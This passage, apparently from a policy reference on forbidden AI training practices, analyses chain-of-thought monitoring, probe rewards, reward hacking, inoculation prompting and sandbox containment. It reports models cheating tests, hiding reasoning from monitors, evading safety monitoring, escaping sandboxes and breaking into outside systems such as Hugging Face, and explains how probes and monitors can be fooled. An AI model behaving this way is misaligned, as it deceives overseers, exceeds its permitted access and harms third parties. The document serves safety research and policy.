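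A monitor's access to the chain of thought is worth protecting only if the text reveals something about what the model is doing. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that the chain of thought often misrepresents how a model reached its answer. About a quarter of the 1,000 recent papers they analysed treated it as a way to interpret a model. Yoshua Bengio signed both this paper and the one by Korbak and colleagues. The two are compatible, because a monitor can be useful if a cheating model often mentions that it is cheating, even if the rest of its reasoning is a poor explanation. But a chain of thought that mentions no cheating is then weak evidence of honesty. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, worried that people were treating the rule as a panacea, since a sufficiently smart deceptive model could choose not to reveal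 its deception in the chain of thought.

### What counts as training on a monitor

Mowshowitz thinks that keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward is easy but not enough, because any use of the monitor's information that affects this model or another one applies some of the forbidden pressure. Suppose a monitor detects that an agent is exploiting a broken test, and the developer repairs the test and trains again. Although no grader has seen the chain of thought, the developer has repaired only the faults that the monitor could find, so the next model may learn to exploit the others. OpenAI's researchers raised this possibility and said they had found no evidence that it had happened.

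If the rule covered such repairs, developers would have to leave known faults in place, which hardly anyone wants. A rule that broad would also cover Korbak and colleagues' suggestion to go back to an earlier version, because the developer would be choosing between models by how well it can monitor them. Under the broadest version of the rule, developers could look at a model's reasoning but could hardly act on what they saw.

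The rule also has the opposite problem, because a developer can obey it exactly and still change the reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique?*, Long (2025) describes asking Anthropic's Claude to add two numbers while thinking only in Spanish, which it did. He then gave it a harder sum and told it to think about cute animals and do no arithmetic. After he adjusted the instructions slightly, it obeyed and got the answer wrong. This puzzled Long because he assumed that training rewarded only the answer, which would give the model no reason to follow instructions about its private thoughts.

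His explanation is that one model writes both the reasoning and the answers. If training makes the model's answers more obedient or more polite, its reasoning is likely to change in the same direction. He predicted that a model penalized for writing the number 5 in its answers would also avoid it in its reasoning, even when it needed the number for a calculation. He later added that other researchers had run a better experiment, in which penalizing a phrase in the answers also removed it from the chain of thought. Using separate models for thinking and answering reduced the effect. Long expected separate models to be less efficient to run and much harder to train, since a developer can't easily tell which of them was responsible for a good answer.

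Korbak and colleagues describe another way to train on the chain of thought indirectly. When people rate a chatbot's answers, they may also see its chain of thought and prefer answers whose reasoning looks pleasant. The grader trained on these ratings sees only the answers, so its inputs look fine, but the ratings already reflect a preference about the reasoning.

This complicates process-based reward, the proposed substitute for training on earnings. Mowshowitz's rule lets a developer reward the plan that the shop's agent submits to a manager, because the plan is an output, but not the private reasoning behind it. But if the manager marks down every plan that mentions weak batteries, the agent may also stop mentioning them in its reasoning. A list that recommended scoring plans and prohibited scoring reasoning would have to define which text counts as which, and scoring the plans would still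 put some pressure on the reasoning.

### Probes as rewards

Researchers can also look for misbehaviour in a model's activations, the numbers its neural network computes as it runs. A probe is a small program trained to recognise a pattern in these numbers, such as one that often accompanies a false claim. A probe is a T in Mowshowitz's terms, so his rule prohibits training the model on the probe's output.

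Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, trains on these signals anyway. *Features as Rewards* (2026), by Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, uses probes to reduce hallucinations, or false statements that a model makes up. Some probes flag claims that the model may have invented. The model then gets a chance to retract or correct each claim, and other probes grade the result to provide the reward. With the probes still running alongside it, the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original.

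As a precaution, Prasad and colleagues applied the probes to a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text, so changes in the new model's own activations couldn't by themselves raise its reward. They also used deliberately simple probes and multiplied the reward by another model's scores for whether the text was legible and on topic. The probes still worked as monitors of the new model after training. Some people on Twitter nonetheless responded that Goodfire had built the Most Forbidden Technique.

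Part of the defence is mathematical. Taufeeque and colleagues point out in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that the usual RL methods use a probe's score only as a number. Write y for a text the model produces, R(y) for the reward for the task, d(y) for the probe's suspicion score, and λ for the size of the penalty. Leaving out some refinements, training changes the model in the direction of the average of

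(R(y) − λd(y)) ∇ log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in the model's parameters that would make y more likely. The probe affects only the bracket in front. A high suspicion score makes the whole text less likely, but it contains no information about how to produce the same text with different activations.

The argument rules out one way for a model to escape a probe, but the penalty on suspicious thoughts in OpenAI's experiment was also just a number, and that training still went wrong. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether probes do better. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four models on programming tasks in which they could cheat. The models stayed honest when the probe's penalty was large enough and a second penalty discouraged them from straying too far from the original model. They also passed as many tests as models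 that had no reason to cheat. With smaller penalties, some learned to get a low suspicion score without being honest.

Gupta and Jenner got worse results when they rewarded a model for producing the harmful text that a probe was supposed to detect. The model learned to evade some kinds of probe but not others. It had no honest way to earn a high reward, whereas Goodfire's model could earn one by stating what it knew and otherwise admitting ignorance. In the charger shop, whether honesty could earn a high reward would depend on the market. When honest trading earns 20 and undetected fraud earns 140, a developer should expect training to push the model much harder to evade a probe used in the reward.

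### Using up the checks

Defenders of probe rewards also argue that the real danger is training on every measure of bad behaviour, which leaves no independent check. All training against bad behaviour needs some measure of it, and almost every measure is imperfect. On this view, a developer may train on one measure if it keeps others to test whether the training worked. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who studies risks from advanced AI, takes roughly this position and adds that developers shouldn't train on anything remotely similar to the check they keep.

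Suppose a developer has three independent checks, each of which misses 20% of frauds. All three miss the same fraud 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the developer trains on one check until it catches nothing, the other two together miss 4%. That may be acceptable if the model also commits fewer frauds. But if the second check looks for much the same thing as the first and fails with it, only the third still works, and the developer misses 20%. If the developer trains on all three, it may miss every fraud and have no way of knowing.

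By this reasoning, it is better to base a reward on probes than on chains of thought, because a developer can train a new probe afterwards on different data or another part of the network. But if a model stops writing its plans down, a second reader of the same text won't find them either.

Developers can't easily tell whether two checks are independent, and a check can fail even when nobody trains on it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that ordinary RL, with no probe in the reward, made general-purpose deception probes far less accurate at detecting cheating on their programming task. A new probe trained on that task still detected the cheating perfectly. A developer who had kept an old probe as an independent check could have been relying on a probe that was no longer reliable.

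Experimenting with probes as a reward is riskier for OpenAI than for Goodfire. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system uses activation probes as its first layer. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and other agents can investigate the full transcript. OpenAI needs this system to catch agents breaking out of their training environments, and using the same probes as a reward might weaken the first layer.

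The rule "keep one independent check" describes the danger better than "never train on T", but developers would find it much harder to apply. They can look up whether a grader reads the chain of thought, but they would need research that is only beginning to find out whether two monitors have the same blind spots.

### Accidental breaches

Two leading developers have accidentally broken even the simplest version of the rule. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several cases at Anthropic, all of which Anthropic disclosed in its risk reports and system cards. OpenAI later disclosed a similar mistake.

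| Models | Training episodes in which the reward could depend on the chain of thought | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Share not given | Apparently, Anthropic had no clear policy on whether to avoid this |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.01%, mostly near the end of training | Technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% | A separate technical error |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | Graders had access to the reasoning |

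The 8% error affected only training on office tasks, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Redwood Research's post. Redwood speculates that many teams at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that someone could have noticed the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 with a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable process for preventing it would have taken a couple of weeks.

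The estimate of a few hours is plausible. Redwood suggests reading 100 random samples of what the grader receives. If 8% are faulty, the chance that all 100 are fine is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. But if only 0.01% are faulty, as in the smaller Opus 4.6 incident, a reviewer reading 100 samples would miss the fault 99% of the time, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. For rare faults, Redwood proposes an automatic test in which a program changes only the chain of thought in a transcript. If the reward changes, the grader is using the chain of thought.

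Redwood praised Anthropic for its openness and noted that Anthropic's safety argument for these models didn't rely much on reading their reasoning, so protecting the chain of thought hadn't been a top priority. In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs and found that its graders had been reading chains of thought too. If specialists could be mistaken about this, other outsiders are unlikely to notice a breach that the developer hasn't reported.

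The damage from a small breach is hard to establish. OpenAI's graders gave similar rewards with and without access to the reasoning, and its monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research reviewed this evidence and concluded that it removed about 80% of the concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

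The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare thoughts. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes and gets a lower reward each time. Because the affected episodes make up 1.5% of all training, this would happen in 15 of every million episodes, too few to change an average score. The model might still learn to leave such thoughts out, and its developer would lose the best evidence that something was wrong. Redwood thought it unlikely (perhaps a 3% chance) that the training had made these models suppress signs of dangerous goals. It couldn't rule this out, partly because OpenAI keeps the total amount of RL secret for commercial reasons, and even a tiny fraction of a very large run may be more training than most published experiments use.

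Redwood also argued that activists and company staff would be wrong to focus too much on this one mistake. New models often learn from text that older models wrote, so they may inherit altered reasoning. Training on a model's answers also changes its reasoning, as Long suspected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that training on answers is a bigger cause of this than the accidents. If he's right, a developer could obey the rule perfectly and still lose much of what the rule is meant to protect.

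### OpenAI's rule for graders

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published at the end of September 2026, sets out early guidelines for RL training. One is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only RL training, not how a company uses or releases the model, and OpenAI expects to revise them.

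OpenAI has since given monitorability a larger role. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, to pass the first of OpenAI's proposed industry limits on capability, developers would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models. It attributes this requirement to OpenAI's finding that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

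This could give developers a new reason to break the rule. If a company needs a good monitorability score before it can build a stronger model, it may be tempted to train for the score. The model could then learn to write reasoning that does well on the test without becoming easier to monitor elsewhere. Developers would need to keep the tests, like the monitors, out of training.

OpenAI has also agreed to a four-month outside assessment, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describes, by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo's staff will examine, among other claims, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether the reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable.

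### How the practice scores

OpenAI's guideline suggests a narrow entry for the list: during RL, do not give a grader a model's chain of thought or anything computed from it. The table shows how this wording scores on the seven criteria. Mowshowitz's broad version would score much worse on the first, third and fifth criteria, because it prohibits almost any response to what a monitor finds.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
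|---|---|---|
| Describes what the developer does | Met | The developer decides what the grader reads before the run |
| Mechanism and evidence | Met | OpenAI's experiment showed the harm under strong pressure, though the effect of a small exposure is uncertain |
| Leaves ordinary practice alone | Partly met | Graders can still score answers and actions, but the wording would prohibit rewards for shorter reasoning |
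| Substitute at a known cost | Partly met | The grader can score the answer alone; OpenAI described the lost performance as small, but nobody has measured it across a whole training programme |
| Detectable breach | Met | A developer can test whether changing the reasoning changes the reward |
| Exception for contained research | Not met | The wording has none, and OpenAI's own experiment would have broken it |
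| Capability threshold and review date | Not met | "Frontier reasoning models" would be a start, but it needs a definition and a date |

The narrow entry scores better than the ban on training for earnings, mostly because the evidence for it is better and its instruction is simpler. It deliberately leaves out probes because the evidence on them is mixed, and prohibiting Goodfire's method would stop work that seems to make models more truthful. A developer that wants to use probes as rewards could instead have a general duty to keep some checks out of training and confirm afterwards that they still work.

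The drawbacks of not training on a model's reasoning may not stay small. Mowshowitz lists several temptations for developers to train on it: a model looks better behaved if its suspicious thoughts disappear, shorter reasoning is cheaper, and users like to read a model's thoughts, which then have to be fit to show them. He suggests hiding or summarizing reasoning that isn't fit to show, and thinks reliable models would be worth a good deal of extra computing even to a selfish company. OpenAI finds that a smaller model run for longer can match the ability of a larger one and be easier to monitor, but uses more computing. It calls this extra computing a monitorability tax.

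A review date matters more here than for most entries, because the rule depends on models reasoning in words. Researchers are already working on designs that let a model reason in its internal activations and write little or nothing down. In 2025, Kokotajlo expected such methods to improve performance within a few years, and most companies to adopt them rather than fall behind. A developer using one would comply with the entry automatically, because neither graders nor monitors would have a chain of thought to read.

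## Training in environments that reward cheating or reach real systems

A fault in the training environment can produce a dangerous model even when the developer chooses a sensible reward and keeps the grader away from the model's reasoning. The environment may let the model earn its reward by cheating, and the developer may notice this and carry on training. Or the model may be able to escape the environment and act on other people's computers. Leading developers stopped some of their training over both problems in 2026, which gives some indication of what developers would lose under a limit on either.

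### How a little cheating grows

The agent in the coding task can repair the sorting function or write code that recognises the three test lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it cheats in 1% of its attempts and always passes, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. The developer trains it to imitate the attempts that passed, then repeats the process. This keeps every cheating attempt but only one honest attempt in five, so each round multiplies the odds of cheating by five:

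odds of cheating after n rounds = (1/99) × 5ⁿ

Over four rounds, cheating rises from 1% of attempts to about 5%, 20%, 56% and 86%. In a real run, the honest attempts would improve too, which would slow the rise. But if the tests are broken and no honest solution can pass, the model has only cheating to imitate, and one round is enough for cheating to take over.

A developer who sees a cheating rate of 1% therefore can't safely wait until the run is over to fix it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February, during training, Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to raise a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a version that hadn't learned these habits, and changed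 the environments before continuing.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

The case for a limit depends on whether cheating on tests leads to other kinds of misbehaviour. If it only led to more cheating on tests, the result would be bad software, which developers would have their own reasons to fix. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, reported that models that learned to cheat in the kind of environments Anthropic uses for its products also misbehaved in other ways. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to unrelated behaviour "emergent misalignment", and others had already seen it in models trained to write insecure code.

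Anthropic ran a larger demonstration in 2026. It trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. It then tested the model in simulated situations, some based on that summer's security incidents, with another language model inventing the results of its actions. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked the simulated systems of the company and of outsiders. It would tamper with its own reward and give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

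After this training, the model misbehaved more than it had before, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the 80 environments caused the change. However, faulty environments were more concentrated here than in an ordinary run, which mixes them with many sound ones, and the experiment doesn't show how many a run can include before the model misbehaves. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which supports its view that its quality control prevented worse incidents.

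*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a replication in which misalignment rose clearly at about the point where a model started to cheat, with no such rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat. This is a correlation, and other differences between the two groups of runs might explain it, but the timing of the rise makes that less likely.

### Telling the model that it may cheat

One remedy for the spread is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. In the coding task, the instructions might say that the aim is to find weaknesses in the tests and that any code that passes is fine. The model still cheats and gets rewarded for it.

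A plausible explanation is that the instruction changes what the model learns from the reward. When a model is rewarded for cheating against the developer's wishes, training strengthens whatever led it to ignore those wishes. But a model that was asked to cheat is following instructions when it writes the same code, so rewarding it doesn't strengthen disobedience.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced the spread, and *Shallow Beliefs* found the same. Its inoculated models scored about as well on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. An experiment on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* used the method for a different purpose. Researchers trained a model to imitate examples of cheating on tests, with instructions that asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. So an inoculating instruction may stop a model from learning to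 cheat, or it may only limit the resulting misalignment, and a developer who wants working software needs to know which has happened.

The main experiment in *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that the explanation above is incomplete. If misalignment spreads because the model cheats while believing that cheating is wrong, then convincing it beforehand that cheating is compatible with good behaviour should also help. The experiment tested this by training a model on made-up documents that said so. The model then expressed the belief much more often than the original did, kept expressing it under hostile questioning and in debate, and described its own cheating more favourably. Yet the misalignment still spread when it learned to cheat, even though attaching an instruction to the task had worked.

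*Conditional misalignment* (2026) also raises a serious objection to the success of inoculation. It argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. Suppose an inoculated model behaves badly in 20% of conversations that resemble its training instructions and never otherwise. If only one test conversation in 100 resembles them, the developer will measure a rate of 0.2% and may conclude that the remedy worked. A fair test would have to include many conversations that resemble the training.

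A list written in a hurry would probably have banned inoculation prompting, because the rules that forbid it sound sensible. "Never tell a model that it may cheat" would rule it out. So would "Never keep rewarding a model for cheating you know about", because the inoculated model earns its reward by cheating. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines for RL training already recommend avoiding any positive reinforcement of reward hacks and adjusting graders to penalise them. A developer who followed that literally couldn't use inoculation.

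Repairing the environment is still better when the developer can do it, because it removes the cheating as well as its spread to other behavior. An entry could require the developer to stop training in the faulty environment until it is repaired, and allow inoculation as a fallback if the developer tests the model afterwards under instructions like those used in training.

### What a developer knows

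A rule that covers only what is "known to be cheating" lets a developer comply by not looking for it. Even a developer that looks may find out late. Anthropic didn't notice how often Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated until most of the model's training was over. It then built automatic reviews of its environments, but by spring 2026 it was producing new environments faster than people could check the review results.

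In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that runs them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings, and put each one back only after it was repaired and passed a new review. Some faults remained, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

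Those dismissals make it hard to word the limit around what a developer knows. If a program flagged an environment and a tired reviewer cleared it, it is unclear whether Anthropic knew that the model was cheating. The limit would work better if it applied as soon as a monitor or reviewer reported cheating. Training in that environment would then stop until a named person had recorded why the report was wrong or what was repaired. The entry would also have to require a review of each environment before the run, so that a developer gains nothing by leaving the monitors off.

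Some cheating will get through any review. An entry that allowed none would stop nearly every large training run, so the limit would have to be above zero. The published experiments don't show where to set it. The arithmetic above suggests basing the limit on both how common cheating is and whether it is increasing.

### Agents that reach real systems

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers in evaluations of the agents' hacking ability. The most notable case was in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A milder incident, during training rather than evaluation, stopped OpenAI's training in September. A research model had gained limited internet access and consulted a public chatbot.

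Most of the serious harm therefore came from testing, and a limit on training would not have prevented it. All four incidents in Anthropic's alignment assessment happened during evaluations. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from RL environments, and found nothing else as severe. Failures can also occur in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a long-running model after it failed during limited internal use, in ways that earlier tests had not covered.

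There are still two reasons to treat training separately. First, training involves a very large number of attempts, so an agent that tries something destructive once in 100,000 episodes will try it about ten times in a run of a million. Second, training changes the model, while evaluation does not. The research model in September was stuck on a search task when it turned to the chatbot. If the grader had checked only the answer, a correct answer from the chatbot would have earned a reward, and the model would have become more likely to look for a way out of its environment the next time it got stuck.

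Impossible tasks make both problems worse. If a model can't solve a task honestly, it can earn the reward only by cheating, and if it has internet access, some of the ways to cheat involve other people's computers. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents often look for other ways to complete unsolvable ones.

Developers can't assume that each model will be safer to connect to real systems than the one before, though they hope that better-behaved models will make isolation less important. Some newer models have behaved better in tests. In a simulated version of its worst incident, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and that two newer models did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in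 56% of cases and its successor, Astra, never did. But the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive than Astra and more inclined to go beyond what users had authorised, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI cancelled its release.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let each kind of work resume separately. It announced wider pauses on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the break-in and the early findings about Astra. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses. It told Axios that it had wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic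 paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Harder, better-tested research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place, after smaller runs and tests |
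| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Eleven days, to 1 October | Stronger controls |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | A program that blocks attempts to escape; for some environments, a review by a person |

When Anthropic described the last pause, most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a reviewer or an updated version of the blocking program. Training on a monitor risks rewarding the model for evading it, so Anthropic had adapted the program to prevent this. OpenAI also kept some smaller experimental runs on hold after restarting the large one.

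Anthropic later decided to delay pretraining by six weeks. The company said it made this decision independently of any security incidents, InfoCom reports.

OpenAI's September pause began about three weeks after it had restarted its largest run. By then it had strengthened its environments and had a written procedure that required staff to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026), citing the website WebProNews, reports that monitoring detected the model's activity within 15 minutes, but that the run didn't stop until two and a half hours later. If the activity triggered a top-priority alert, staff missed the deadline by a wide margin.

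In late October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. Anthropic had made a similar change two weeks earlier, according to Infobae, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI's models still need to learn to search the web and use online applications, so the company built what it calls an offline world, a stored collection of web content. All of OpenAI's leading models now train this way, according to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*. OpenAI has set no end date, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says the block will stay until the company feels its safeguards are adequate.

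Two competing developers have adopted nearly the same limit within weeks, which is strong evidence that such a limit is practical. But a ban on internet access would not have prevented the incidents by itself. The September run was already supposed to be offline. In the four incidents Anthropic assessed, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open.

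The entry therefore has to require developers to test their isolation as well as set it up. When OpenAI had its own agents attack its training environments, they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research had found several more by 23 October. OpenAI warned that more capable models might discover flaws it doesn't yet know about. Since a developer can't promise that no model will ever get out, it can instead promise to test its isolation against the strongest attacker it has.

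### How the two practices score

The table's entry on cheating is "Do not continue RL in an environment after finding that the model cheats there." The entry on access is "Do not use RL to train a capable agent in an environment connected to the live internet or to other people's systems."

| Criterion | Continuing after cheating | Access to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Describes what the developer does | Partly met: the developer decides whether to continue, but learns of the cheating only during the run | Met: the developer decides what to connect and can test the isolation beforehand |
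| Mechanism and evidence | Met: models that learned to cheat became worse in other ways, and comparable models did not | Partly met: the harm is real, but most of it occurred in evaluations |
| Leaves ordinary practice alone | Partly met: some cheating occurs in most large runs, and the wording would ban inoculation | Partly met: leading developers already train offline, but it would stop agents that learn from real use |
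| Substitute at a known cost | Partly met: repair or remove the environment; Anthropic's overhaul took about a month | Partly met: a stored copy of the web works, but OpenAI has not said how much ability it costs |
| Detectable breach | Partly met: monitors miss some cheating and reviewers dismiss some warnings | Partly met: network records help, but a model may use a route nobody knew about |
| Exception for contained research | Not met: Anthropic's experiment with 80 faulty environments would have broken it | Met: contained research already complies |
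| Capability threshold and review date | Not met | Not met: "capable" needs a measure, and OpenAI's own restriction has no date |

Neither entry scores as well as the ban on giving graders the chain of thought. The entry on access is closer to being usable. Drafters could borrow part of its threshold from OpenAI, which in August required its new monitoring for models "of Sol capability or higher". A developer can test how a model compares with an existing one before the run, although outsiders can't easily repeat the test.

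OpenAI said that securing its research environments had caused great cost and delay, and estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. Smaller developers may find isolation and monitoring hard to afford, which is another reason for a threshold.

The entry on access also overlaps with the ban on training for earnings. It would rule out training an agent in a charger shop with a real bank account and real customers, whatever the reward. But it would still allow training in the simulated shop, where the agent could learn to commit fraud and keep doing it after release.

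### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, eight days after its training incident, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. "Continuing" means the requirement would also apply to runs already under way.

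A safety case would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines on alignment training call for both people and AI agents to check the training data. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which the training run must stop. For containment, they would first analyse whether it is safe to use partly trained versions of the model to attack its sandbox, then do so. They would also attack every service the model could access. Monitoring would run live and alert someone on call. The developer would also store records of the agents' actions in a form that no model or employee could alter.

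IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the proposal, several senior managers, such as the research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a top-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. This rule would have helped on 20 September. If a model turned out to be misaligned, the company should be able to trace where it had used that model to generate data or grade other models.

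A list of forbidden practices permits everything it doesn't mention, whereas a safety case requires the developer to justify the whole training recipe before proceeding. Suppose the charger shop's developer plans to use the bank balance as the reward. An engineer can find that practice on the list and change the plan. If the developer relies on a safety case instead, the engineer has to persuade several managers that the agent won't learn to hide fraud, and the managers have to judge the argument.

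The safety case deals better with things nobody foresaw. A developer who wants to use inoculation prompting can explain why and show the test results, without waiting for someone to amend a list. The managers can also object to a combination of choices that would each pass on its own, such as hard tasks, weak graders and a partly isolated network. But a safety case is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so its outcome depends on who judges it, and the managers with a veto work for the company that loses time and money when they use it. OpenAI itself calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried all of it out.

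It probably makes sense to use both safety cases and simple prohibitions, because a company starts only a few frontier training runs but builds a great many training environments. It has time to argue for weeks about each run, but Anthropic's reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of environments. Nobody will write a careful safety case for every environment, but a program can check every one against a short list of prohibitions. OpenAI's guidelines already combine the two, since they are about safety cases but include a simple prohibition on showing a model's reasoning to graders. A safety case could then start from compliance with the list and focus on whatever the list doesn't cover.

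By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI's leaders have since proposed industry limits on capability that would also require proof of safeguards, but InfoCom notes that they did not say how the limits would be enforced or what part governments would play.

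## Writing a limit on training for earnings

Cotra's contacts rejected training purely for earnings in conversation, so nobody had to write a rule that a developer could check a plan against. The three drafts below are this reference's own attempts at such a rule. Each is tested on the same eight training plans, which range from a program that ranks advertisements to a model that researchers train to commit fraud so that they can study it. Versions 1 and 2 fail, and Version 3 fixes most of their faults.

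### Version 1: "Do not train AI to make money"

Version 1 covers the charger shop. It also covers the simple pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues trained on profit, software that picks the highest-earning advertisement for a web page, and nearly every trading program. None of these can lie to a customer, and the companies that use them would probably ignore the list.

Part of the problem is defining "AI". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they concede that their definition of AI is possibly too broad and needs refining so that it clearly excludes spellcheckers.

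"To make money" is ambiguous too. It could refer to the developer's motive, and in that sense companies train almost all commercial models to make money, because they plan to sell access to them. Or it could refer to the reward. Version 1 would then no longer apply if the shop's developer rewarded the agent for five-star reviews instead. Version 1 would also allow training for votes or followers, although El and Zou's models put more disinformation into campaign messages after training to win votes.

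### Version 2: "Do not train a general-purpose agent with RL whose only reward is financial results"

This is better because "general-purpose agent" excludes the pricing and advertising programs, and because a developer can see what the reward is by reading the program that computes it, without asking about anyone's motives.

The weak word is "only". Suppose the charger shop's developer adds a politeness score from 0 to 100 and sets

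reward = 0.99 × profit + 0.01 × politeness.

Financial results are no longer the only reward, so the developer has complied. In the invented figures given earlier, honest trading earned an average of 100 a month and subtle deception earned 128, after penalties.

| Behaviour | Profit | Politeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and polite | 100 | 100 | 100.00 |
| Honest and rude | 100 | 0 | 99.00 |
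| Deceptive and polite | 128 | 100 | 127.72 |
| Deceptive and rude | 128 | 0 | 126.72 |

Even a rude fraud beats polite honesty by almost 27 points. Training will favour an agent that cheats customers politely.

A cap on the financial share wouldn't solve this. An agent can be equally polite whether or not it cheats, so politeness adds the same amount to both rewards. If profit has weight w, deception leads by 28w points, which is still 14 points at a weight of 50%.

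The second term helps only if it falls when the agent cheats. A perfect honesty score would give 100 to an honest agent and 0 to a deceptive one. The honest agent would then get 100 in total and the deceptive one 128w, where w is the weight on profit, so the honest agent would score higher if w were below about 78%. But a developer who had such a score could already detect the fraud.

Changing the units of the reward also gets around Version 2. If a client pays $50 for each task it accepts from a coding agent, the developer can record the reward as 1 per accepted task instead of $50. The reward is then no longer financial, but the training is the same.

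The international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues quote as a precedent, avoids the problem with "only" by prohibiting lasers designed to blind people "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". This works for weapons because a laser either has this function or doesn't. Similar wording would work badly for rewards, because a ban on any agent with money as one of its rewards would cover a coding agent that loses a fraction of a point for each dollar of computing it uses. The draft therefore needs a word for how much financial results count toward the agent's reward.

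### Version 3: a combination of conditions

Version 3 drops money altogether and describes the dangerous combination instead:

Do not use RL to train an agent if all three of these conditions hold:

1. the agent can run a simulated business for a year without going bankrupt;
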